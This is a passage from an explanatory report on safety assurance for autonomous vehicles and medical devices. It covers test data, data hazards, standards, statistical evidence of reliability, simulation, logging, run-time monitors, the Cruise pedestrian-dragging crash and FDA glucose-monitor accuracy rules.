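The test data must also be separate from the data used to choose a model, because the model that scores best in a comparison probably owes part of its score to chance. Suppose 20 candidate detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians, and developers test them on 1,000 pedestrians. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically seem to miss only 3.7%. Testing it on new pedestrians would, on average, give the true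 5%.

Information can also leak between the training and test sets when developers split video frames at random. At 30 frames a second, a person visible for ten seconds appears in 300 nearly identical images. If 240 go into training and 60 into testing, the detector can pass the test by recognising the same coat in the same street. Splitting the data by journey or by place avoids this. If the detector will be used in new cities, developers need to test it in cities absent from the training data.

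The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), in its objectives for autonomous systems, also describes verification data as independent of the development team, but allows it to overlap with the other data. AMLAS's stricter rule is justified because developers who know about a particular image can nearly always find a model that handles it without fixing the wider weakness it revealed.

Verification data also has a different purpose, so it doesn't need to be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues want the team that collects it to think like an adversary and include more difficult but realistic cases than ordinary driving would produce, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The detector's error rate on this data is therefore not an estimate of its error rate in ordinary driving.

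### Data as a source of hazard

Safety depends on more data than the training images. The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists properties that any safety-related data may need, including integrity, completeness, consistency, accuracy, timeliness, traceability and sequencing. Its *Data Safety Guidance* treats the loss of a property as the hazard. Whether a property has been lost depends on how the data are used, since a figure may be recent enough for one purpose and too old for another.

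Accurate data can become dangerous when it is no longer timely. Suppose a patient's glucose is 12 millimoles per litre and an insulin pump gives a dose to lower it. Half an hour later the glucose is 8, but the radio link has failed and the pump still has the old reading. Because 12 is still a plausible value, the pump accepts it and gives a second dose for a problem it has already treated. The pump's designers can prevent this overdose by attaching a time to every reading and making the pump refuse to give a dose based on an old one.

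Glucose readings that arrive in the wrong order can make a falling level look like a rising one, which is a loss of sequencing. A missing record of the insulin pump's last dose is a loss of completeness. Each loss needs its own defence, and a more accurate sensor would not prevent either.

Developers must also decide how much effort to put into each item of data. An earlier edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance combines the severity and likelihood of possible harm to give a Data Safety Assurance Level. For the pump, a stale reading could kill, and the likelihood depends on how often the link fails and whether anything else would stop the second dose. The timestamp on each reading would therefore get a high level, and the patient's choice of screen colour would get a low one. The 2026 edition keeps these levels, and one of its six principles requires confidence in the data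 in proportion to its contribution to risk. Another requires developers to maintain all the principles when they reuse data for a new purpose, such as training a British car on JAAD.

### What the standards and the law require

ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, gives developers a common vocabulary and a set of measures, including balance, diversity and representativeness. Other parts cover how an organisation should manage and govern data quality. The series doesn't specify how representative a pedestrian data set has to be, because that depends on what the detector is for.

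ISO/PAS 8800 applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of the vehicle's AI. The standard treats a data set much like a component, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. It asks developers to analyse how faults in the data could affect safety, but leaves the choice of methods to them. Aviation regulators ask for similar evidence under the name of learning assurance.

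Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these expectations into law. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must also document where the data came from, how they prepared and labelled them, and what gaps and biases they found.

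Article 10 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning whoever develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act as adopted in 2024 has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first is listed uses, such as recruitment. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, which would normally include an insulin pump whose AI controls the dose. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the laws for those vehicles.

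The data requirements do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### How long must a system run without failing?

Good training data make a safe car more likely, but developers still have to show how often the finished car fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial, such as each mile or each approach to a crossing, and that trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, developers need a run so long that a car with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

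(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The developers therefore need about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

The rule applies to test data too. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, developers need to test it on about 300 different wheelchair users without a miss. With only 20 users and no misses, they can only show that the miss rate is below about 14%.

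In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the calculation to fatal crashes. There were then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Showing that driverless cars were at least as safe would take 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

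Waymo has since reported 127 million miles driven without a human driver through September 2025. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA cited that autumn, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 2.6 years.

The requirement of 3/*p* miles holds only if those miles are free of failures. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and someone in another vehicle died. Few people would call this a failure of Waymo's software, but the American death rate also includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong. If an analyst counts one death, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*p*, or 435 million miles. Two deaths raise it to about 578 million. The analyst must choose the rule for counting deaths before looking at the crashes.

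### What the fleet comparisons show

Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they provide useful evidence sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was injured.

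The same mileage provides very little evidence about deaths. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would be involved in an average of about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, with a 54% chance of none. A record of no deaths over that distance would therefore barely distinguish a very safe car from an average driver.

Waymo's own staff made the comparison, which is an obvious objection to it, but their paper went through peer review. American crash-reporting rules also make many of the underlying reports public, so others can check much of the work. The human crash rate is harder to measure. Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate makes the driverless cars look better. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes.

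Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (2024) compared insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, including a group in recent models with modern safety equipment. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Claims don't depend on police reports, but they measure liability, so they may omit crashes that someone else caused.

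There is good evidence that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they drove. That evidence does not apply to other companies or to cities with snow, and it does not automatically apply to later software. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, so the miles driven before that day provided no evidence about it. An average over all crashes can also improve while one rare and serious kind of crash gets worse.

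### Combining miles with earlier evidence

The 3/*p* rule ignores everything that developers knew before the first mile. Bayesian methods include it. Suppose that design reviews, simulations and track tests leave an assessor 90% confident that a car's rate of fatal crashes is no more than a tenth of the human rate. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that a good car has exactly a tenth of the human rate, and that a bad one is only just worse than a human driver. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is good is

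0.9e^(−*gn*)/(0.9e^(−*gn*) + 0.1e^(−*bn*)),

where *g* is the good car's rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, and *b* is the bad car's, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The confidence reaches 95% after about 76 million miles, compared with 275 million for the rule without earlier evidence.

The saving depends on starting at 90% confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 300 million miles, slightly more than RAND's figure. The starting confidence therefore needs a justification beyond the developer's enthusiasm. A fatal crash is ten times as likely with the bad car as with the good one, so a single crash would reduce the confidence from 95% to about 66%, and the car would need another 235 million miles to return to 95%.

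An assessor can rarely defend an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the 90% above. Its result is the lowest confidence given by any set of probabilities that agrees with those beliefs. For the run without a death, the cautious assumptions about the good and bad cars already produce this lowest value.

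### What a log must record about each failure

The method is conservative only about the data it receives. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when a log records that a failure occurred but not which kind. Its example is a monitor that checks a driverless car's plans and either allows each plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous plan.

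They derived the lowest justified confidence for an assessor who knows only the number of failures, and for one who also knows the type of each. Both start 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions, and believe that neither type of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. Both want to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some limit.

The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but then it can make a large one. If the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor who knows the type needs about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the other assessor needs. At ten decisions a second, 10 trillion decisions take about 32,000 years of driving, though a fleet would share them.

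This happens because a sceptic who knows the type of failure can make a more damaging argument. Suppose the monitor allowed a dangerous plan. The sceptic may assume that a good monitor would do this perhaps once in 10¹⁵ decisions, and that nearly all its failures would be needless interventions. The observed failure is then very strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once can't make this argument and so regains confidence too easily. When Salako and Muhammad assumed a minimum rate only for all failures combined, rather than for each type, no number of correct decisions was enough to restore confidence.

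If the logs don't record whether each failure was a needless intervention or a missed danger, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest result. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. This method is safe, but it may be so pessimistic that recording the failure types from the start is the only practical choice.

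The numbers in these calculations are illustrative, and the log in the paper is invented. The infinite requirement shows how sensitive the worst case is to an assumption, and a real assessor would probably have evidence to rule it out. The analysis also assumes that every label is correct and, in its main part, that every decision is independent, although consecutive decisions on the road concern almost the same scene. The researchers tested the independence assumption separately and found that, if there is any doubt about it, a very long run without failures can eventually lower the worst-case confidence, because a sceptic can attribute the run to a long stretch of easy conditions.

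Labelling failures correctly takes work because an intervention changes what happens next. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, braking may still have been unnecessary. To find out, developers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other road users would have reacted. If the monitor allows the plan and nothing else intervenes, later recordings can usually show whether that was the right decision.

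### When does a simulated mile count?

Simulation can provide millions of trials without endangering anyone, and it can include events too rare or dangerous to stage. Random scenarios mostly resemble ordinary driving, so researchers try to concentrate on edge cases, the rare situations near the limits of the ODD. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) generate these cases with language models that run on a laptop. One model proposes a scenario from descriptions of the system, its requirements and its surroundings. Another criticises the proposal, and the first revises it. A simulator runs the revised scenario and measures how well the system handles it. The program uses the results to decide whether to vary a difficult scenario or try a new one.

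Hodge and colleagues report that this method finds more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods. That result measures how well the search works, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the search doesn't show how often a real system would meet each scenario. Suppose a car meets one scenario every million miles and fails in 5% of runs, which makes one failure per 20 million miles. If it meets another scenario every thousand miles and fails in 0.1% of runs, it fails once per million miles. The second scenario causes 20 times as many failures, although the first looks far worse in the test results.

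Failures and successes in simulation also differ in value as evidence. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulator revealed faults in a robot's navigation. Developers can confirm such a fault on a test track, so finding it is useful even if the simulator is inaccurate in other ways. A success is evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces whatever could cause a failure in the real world. A million simulated crossings without a collision show that the collision rate in the simulator is below 3 in a million. But if one real crossing in 10,000 has a feature that the simulator omits and that causes a collision, the real rate is at least 100 in a million.

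Developers need to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track and compare the results. If the car detects a pedestrian dummy from 61 metres in the simulator but from 52 metres on the track, the simulated car has 9 metres more in which to react and brake than the real one, which is about 0.65 seconds at 50 km/h. The comparison should cover the conditions that matter most, since a simulator that matches dry daylight may still produce unrealistic rain. Developers should also record the simulator's version and settings so that someone else can repeat each run.

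Artificial training images need a similar check. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest using them to fill some of JAAD's gaps, provided they very closely resemble real images. A detector can learn to recognise artificial fog by traces of the software that produced it, so only a test in real fog can show that the extra images helped. The researchers consider more recording on British streets the better solution for British crossings. Hodge and colleagues note that SACE recommends simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it.

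### Records that explain a decision

After a crash, investigators need to know what the car measured, what its software inferred from those measurements, and why it selected the action it did. In Tempe, the NTSB could trace how the software's classification of the pedestrian changed because the car had saved each label. A recording of only the car's speed and braking would have shown only that it braked too late.

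Legal minimums can fall well short of this. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a recorder that stores when the system is switched on, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, among other events. These records help to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they don't show what the system detected. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs for at least six months, but these duties do not apply directly to cars.

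Salako and Muhammad propose logging each decision with the software's version and configuration, the operating conditions, and the inputs needed to judge the decision later. They cite the Safety Pilot, a large American trial of connected vehicles, as a precedent. Its researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later sorted the warnings into correct, false and missed.

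For the car that passes a parked van at a crossing, a sufficient record would include:

- the camera, radar and lidar data from the seconds before the decision, all on one clock;
- the objects in the world model with their probabilities, and which pavement the car had marked as hidden;
- the plans that the car considered, how it scored them, and which one it carried out;
- the versions of the software and map, and any messages to or from a remote assistant.

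For each version of the detector, the developers also need to record the training data, the instructions to the labellers, and the test results. Without these records, investigators may discover that the detector missed a child but be unable to tell whether the training data contained any children. Developers need version records for the whole fleet too, as NHTSA's questions about Tesla's visibility update showed.

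A car cannot store all the data its sensors produce. Twelve cameras that each produce 30 images a second, at 1,280 by 960 pixels and one byte per pixel, generate about 1.6 terabytes an hour before compression. Developers therefore often have the car overwrite old data and save a recording only when an event such as hard braking or a collision triggers it.

Saving recordings only when an event triggers them loses some of the most important failures. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian who jumps out of the way in time, it doesn't brake and nothing triggers a recording, whereas every needless stop triggers one. The log will then contain many false alarms and hardly any missed pedestrians, and an assessor who uses it to estimate how often each error occurs will get both rates wrong. Developers can correct for this by also saving recordings at random times and having people or a slower, more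 accurate program search them for pedestrians the car missed.

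## How can the system tell that it knows too little?

Searching recordings for missed pedestrians helps developers improve the next version of the software, but a car also needs to detect while driving that its information has become inadequate. It can't compare its belief state with the real street because it observes the street only through its sensors. Developers therefore add programs called run-time monitors, which check for conditions that often accompany a wrong belief, such as an old reading or an image unlike any in the training data.

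### Checking the measurements

The simplest check is the age of each measurement. At 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres a second, so an image half a second old shows a stationary person 7 metres further away than they are now. A faulty camera may keep sending the same image with a new timestamp. A monitor can detect this by comparing successive images, because random noise makes separately captured images differ slightly.

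The system can also check whether a value is physically possible. If the measured speed jumps from 50 to 80 km/h in a tenth of a second, the car would have to accelerate at more than 80 m/s², far more than any road car can. But this check misses slow errors. A speed sensor that drifts by 0.1 km/h every second is wrong by 6 km/h after a minute.

Comparing two sensors can expose such a drift. The monitor divides the difference between their readings by √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. Suppose a lidar with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres puts an object at 40 metres, and a camera with a standard deviation of 2 metres puts it at 46. The result is about 3, which independent, normally distributed errors would reach or exceed only about 0.3% of the time. A camera reading of 43 metres would give about 1.5, which is unremarkable.

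A disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, and two sensors that fog affects in the same way may give the same wrong reading. The map can provide another check. If the lidar normally detects a mapped building from 80 metres and now does not, something is probably limiting its view, though it may be a lorry rather than fog.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that it reports 1,000 pedestrians with a confidence of about 98%, and only 880 of them are real. Developers can often correct such overconfidence by temperature scaling. The network gives each class a raw score *z*, which it normally converts to a probability. Developers divide the scores by a number *T* first:

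*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*)/Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

With scores of 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "not a pedestrian", *T* = 1 gives a confidence of 98% and *T* = 2 gives 88%. Developers choose the *T* that best fits labelled examples not used for training. Scaling doesn't change which class is most likely, so it corrects the confidence but not misclassifications.

Conformal prediction gives a margin of error instead of a corrected probability. Suppose that software predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and developers want a circle that contains the true position 95% of the time. They proceed as follows:

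1. They set aside recordings of 999 pedestrians that they did not use for training.
2. For each one, they measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. They sort the 999 errors and take the 950th smallest, say 0.8 metres. With *n* recordings and a permitted error rate *α*, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. On the road, the car draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each prediction and treats the pedestrian as possibly being anywhere inside it.

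The next pedestrian's error, added to the 999 already recorded, brings the total to 1,000. If the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The error therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 950 smallest, which gives the guarantee. This holds however bad the prediction software is, although bad software will need a larger circle.

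The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which fails if developers recorded the 999 pedestrians in clear weather and the car is now in fog. It also holds only on average across all conditions. If 5% of pedestrians appear in rain, the circle could contain 96% of those in dry weather but only 76% of those in rain, and still reach 95% overall. Developers can calibrate separately for rain if they have enough recordings of it. To limit errors to one in 10,000, they need at least 9,999 pedestrians, and a thousand images of the same person don't count as a thousand pedestrians.

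Neither method helps with something the software has no class for. The formula above divides the whole probability among known classes, so for an escaped horse, the probabilities of pedestrian, car and cyclist still add up to one.

### Detecting an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector is designed to flag the horse as unfamiliar. One common kind uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an input is, given how its properties normally vary together.

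The detector starts from a network that has already learned to classify objects. Before choosing a label, the network converts each image to a list of numbers called features. Developers run the training images through it and calculate the average features *μ* of each class. They also calculate a matrix *Σ* that records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. For a new image with features *x*, the detector calculates

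*D* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*))

for every class and keeps the smallest result. If this is above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Real features are numerous and rarely have names, but two familiar measurements show how it works. Suppose that the heights and widths of pedestrians in images have a correlation of 0.9, because people close to the camera look both taller and wider. A shape that is two standard deviations above average in both height and width has a distance of 2.1. A shape that is two standard deviations above average in height but two below in width has a distance of 8.9, although each measurement is just as far from its average. A threshold of 3.0 would accept the first shape and flag the second. If both measurements are normally distributed, it would also flag about 1% of ordinary pedestrians.

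Developers can also set the threshold by the conformal method. They calculate the distances of 999 ordinary images and use the 990th smallest as the threshold. This limits false alarms to 1% of ordinary inputs if those inputs are exchangeable with the 999 images. They can't limit misses in the same way, because nobody has a representative sample of unforeseen inputs.

The system is likely to miss some unfamiliar objects because its network learned features for telling known classes apart, and an unfamiliar object may have much the same texture or shape as a familiar one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the feature gap. For example, a lorry with a large photograph of a road on its rear doors could have the features of an open road.

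### What such a detector contributes to a safety case

The review, published in October 2025, finds uses for these detectors throughout development. When developers write the specification, they can set a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, which is easier to test than a requirement that the system be "robust". They can also use a detector to find gaps in the training data and images that don't belong there. During verification, a detector can show where the model is unreliable, and its results can form part of the criteria for release. In operation, it can flag single strange inputs and gradual changes, such as crops growing taller around a farm robot, where no single image is unusual.

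The remedy for an alarm depends on its cause. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a car built for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its operational design domain. Developers could respond by keeping the car out of China. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may include few examples of it, in which case developers could collect more. If the images do include the sign but the software has failed to learn it, they could retrain the model.

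A detector of unfamiliar inputs can't show that familiar inputs are safe, since the person a car hits may look ordinary. Unfamiliar inputs aren't necessarily dangerous either. The review gives the example of a robot trained under white ceilings, which should work normally under a black one. Hodge and colleagues disagree with some researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as "unsafe" and judge a system's safety by its detector's accuracy. They also point out that most research examines how unfamiliar data affect a component, not what then happens to the vehicle.

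Test results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. Inputs that closely resemble the training data are much harder to detect than obviously different ones. In one comparison that the review cites, no method was best for every data set and model. Very few papers report how long a detector takes, and even fewer give the worst case, although any delay lengthens the stopping distance.

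### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and raises false alarms for 1% of ordinary ones. In a million inputs, it then catches 95 of the 100 novel ones and raises 9,999 false alarms among the other 999,900. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are genuine.

The learned world model tested on recorded traffic had the same problem with dangerous actions, and its false-alarm rate was ten times the rate assumed here.

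A car that checks ten inputs a second with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. If it stopped each time, it would hardly move. For half of its alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

Developers might have the car react only after three alarms in a row. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of repeating in the following image, 0.64% of ordinary inputs complete a run of three, compared with about one in a million if false alarms were independent. Even if the rule missed none of the novel inputs that the detector catches, fewer than 1 in 60 reactions would be to a novel input.

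Independent evidence helps more. One alarm multiplies the odds of a novel input by 95, from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. If a second detector has the same rates, uses another sensor and makes independent errors, alarms from both raise the probability of a novel input to about 47%. The car can also disregard strange inputs that don't affect its decision, such as an advertising balloon above the rooftops. It might take a closer look after one alarm, slow down after two, and stop only if something unidentified is in its path.

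### Recognising the edge of the domain

The images a car receives can all resemble its training data even when the car is somewhere it was not designed to drive. Hawkins and colleagues describe an accident that diverts a car designed for motorways onto a minor road. A separate monitor therefore has to compare the car's location and conditions with its operational design domain.

The monitor often has to use a substitute for the condition in the specification. One car in the guidance cannot measure rainfall in the units its domain uses, so it relies on the sensor that controls the windscreen wipers. The car treats the fast wiper setting as the edge of its domain, although the wipers switch to that setting a little before the rain reaches the permitted maximum. A drone may also use a simpler and stricter rule than its domain requires. Its domain allows winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to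 20 km/h, but the drone applies a wind limit of 12 km/h.

The margin has to allow for the time the system needs to react. Suppose a car's present speed is safe only when visibility is at least 60 metres. If fog is reducing visibility by 2 metres a second and the car needs 10 seconds to recognise this and slow down, it has to start reacting when it can still see 80 metres.

Near a limit, small changes can make the monitor switch repeatedly between "inside" and "outside". Developers can prevent this by setting different limits for leaving and returning. A car might leave its domain when rain exceeds 8 millimetres an hour and return only after rain has stayed below 6 for several minutes.

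Giving up control early is not always safe. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that steers itself only where the channel is wide enough. If it keeps steering itself into a narrow stretch, it may run aground, but if it wrongly gives up control in a wide one, the crew may not be ready to take over. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine how the system approaches and crosses the boundary of autonomous operation in both directions, and whether it could recognise each change too early, too late or by mistake.

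A system may also continue under tighter limits, which the guidance calls a reduced operating domain. A passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail can use only its short-range ones to take its passengers to a safe place at low speed. If those sensors reach 20 metres, the stopping calculation gives a maximum speed of about 46 km/h on a dry road and 34 km/h on a slippery one. An insulin pump that loses its connection to the patient's records might keep its present rate until the connection returns or a clinician intervenes. The pump's designers have to justify that choice too, because a constant rate can become wrong.

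### Choosing a response

Each response to inadequate information needs some information of its own.

| Response | When it helps | What the system must still establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather more information | Another view or reading could settle the question | That it is safe to wait, or to move for a better view | The car blocks a crossing while creeping forward |
| Slow down | Something may be beyond or hidden from the car's view | How far it can see, and what is behind it | A vehicle runs into the back of it |
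| Enter a reduced domain | A known fault or condition affects only some abilities | Which abilities it still has | It relies on a sensor that has also failed |
| Ask a remote human | A person could interpret the scene, and there is time | That it can wait safely, and what to ask | The answer is late or wrong |
| Seek a minimal risk condition | The system can't safely continue | Where it is, and whether the way to a stopping place is clear | It moves into danger, or stops in a dangerous place |

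Ma and colleagues want a car to look again, wait or give up a manoeuvre when its assumptions fail. They also want it to check in advance that its backup plan is feasible. Stopping isn't always a feasible backup plan. For example, a walking robot with a heavy load would fall over if it froze in the middle of a step.

The right fallback also changes with the surroundings. A small submarine that has gone too deep can rise, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that a drone blown out to sea should not make its usual emergency landing. For some systems they recommend several protective behaviours instead of a single action. For example, a satellite that loses contact with the ground can point its solar panels at the sun and its antenna at the earth, and wait for commands.

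### What a remote helper needs

A remote helper has not been following the journey and has to work out what is happening from what the car sends. The helper needs current images of every side towards which the car might move, with their age, and a recording of the preceding seconds, because the important event may already be over. The software's conclusions, uncertainties and next planned action also help. A yes-or-no question, like the one Waymo's car sent about the school bus, supplies little of this information.

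People need time to take over even when they are in the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to get the steering of an automated car under stable control. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost 490 metres in that time. They also warn that people who seldom intervene lose their skill, and that someone who doesn't understand what the system is doing may override a safe decision. A remote helper is therefore useful mainly once the car is somewhere it can wait.

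Waiting times depend on how many cars share a helper. Suppose each car requests help once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds on average. With 60 cars, the helper is busy half the time. In a standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and answers vary widely in length, a car then waits 30 seconds on average before the helper starts on its request. With 100 cars, the average wait is two and a half minutes. If a car instead requested help with each of the 360 false alarms an hour in the earlier example, it alone would need three full-time helpers.

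A car that waits in a traffic lane may hold up an ambulance or cause a collision behind it. Developers therefore have a reason to make the car pull over before it asks for help.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, then commissioned a technical review from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from that review and a law firm's report.

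The taxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi's software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, and she ended up in front of the taxi.

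By then the software had stopped tracking her reliably. The taxi braked because the software detected something in the space ahead and treated it as a possible person, but the taxi still hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane, about half a second earlier than it did.

The taxi stopped with the woman beneath it and set off again about 0.05 seconds later. According to the recall documents published by NHTSA, its response to a collision depended on who else was involved, which part of the car they hit and how severe the impact seemed. In some cases it would stay where it was, and in many it would pull out of traffic. The software had classified this impact as a side collision, although the front of the car had hit her. She was low and so close that the taxi's own body largely hid her from its lidar.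 Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software also failed to identify that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, but the software selected that manoeuvre using the same world model that had just lost track of her. A fallback gives little independent protection if it relies on the world model that has failed.

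A much simpler check, for wheel slip, stopped the taxi. The woman's body was holding the car back, so the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 32 km/h, far faster than the car was moving. The taxi detected the slip and stopped about three seconds later, without identifying the cause. Without this check, it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. They reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, so they would probably have kept the taxi still if it had waited for them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. The taxi first sent them a three-second clip that showed only the collision, and a longer clip also omitted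 the dragging. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw that evening. This is a good reason to record the remote staff's view as well as the car's.

Waiting a few seconds would have added little to the obstruction, though Cruise had a reason to clear the road quickly, since people had strongly criticised it for stranded taxis that blocked traffic. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This admission is more persuasive because Exponent's report has redactions and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

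Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this was the kind of failure that SOTIF covers. Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023. According to NHTSA, the recalled cars might pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were.

Under a stricter condition that Koopman proposes, a car may move after a collision only if it knows unambiguously where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath it. Sensors with a blind spot close to the car can't establish this from current readings alone, so the car also has to remember who was nearby and treat anyone it has not seen leave as possibly still there. The car in San Francisco had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the collision, and one of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

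## How do the requirements differ between roads, aircraft, ships and medicine?

Koopman's condition for moving a car after a collision requires the car to know where everyone is, but someone still has to decide how reliable that knowledge must be. A regulator can set a figure, such as the share of a sensor's readings that must fall within 15% of the true value, or it can leave the figure to the developers and ask them to argue that their information is good enough for the decisions it supports. American rules for glucose monitors set figures, the new international rules for ships and driverless cars mostly call for an argument, and aviation rules do both.

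### Glucose monitors and insulin pumps

In an automated insulin dosing system, a sensor under the skin typically estimates the patient's glucose every five minutes, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. These parts may come from different companies. The company that writes the dosing software can't test every sensor a patient might connect, so it needs some assurance about the readings from all of them.

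The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides this by setting minimum accuracies for monitors that send their readings to other devices. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) put into federal regulations the requirements the agency had applied since classifying the first such monitor, the Dexcom G6, in March 2018. The manufacturer must run a clinical study that compares the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of the patients' blood at the same time. The table shows the requirements for adults. A level of 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is about 3.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and 180 mg/dL is about 10 mmol/L.

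| Sensor reading | Close agreement with the blood value | Limit on large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% of readings within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Whole range | More than 87% within 20% | – |

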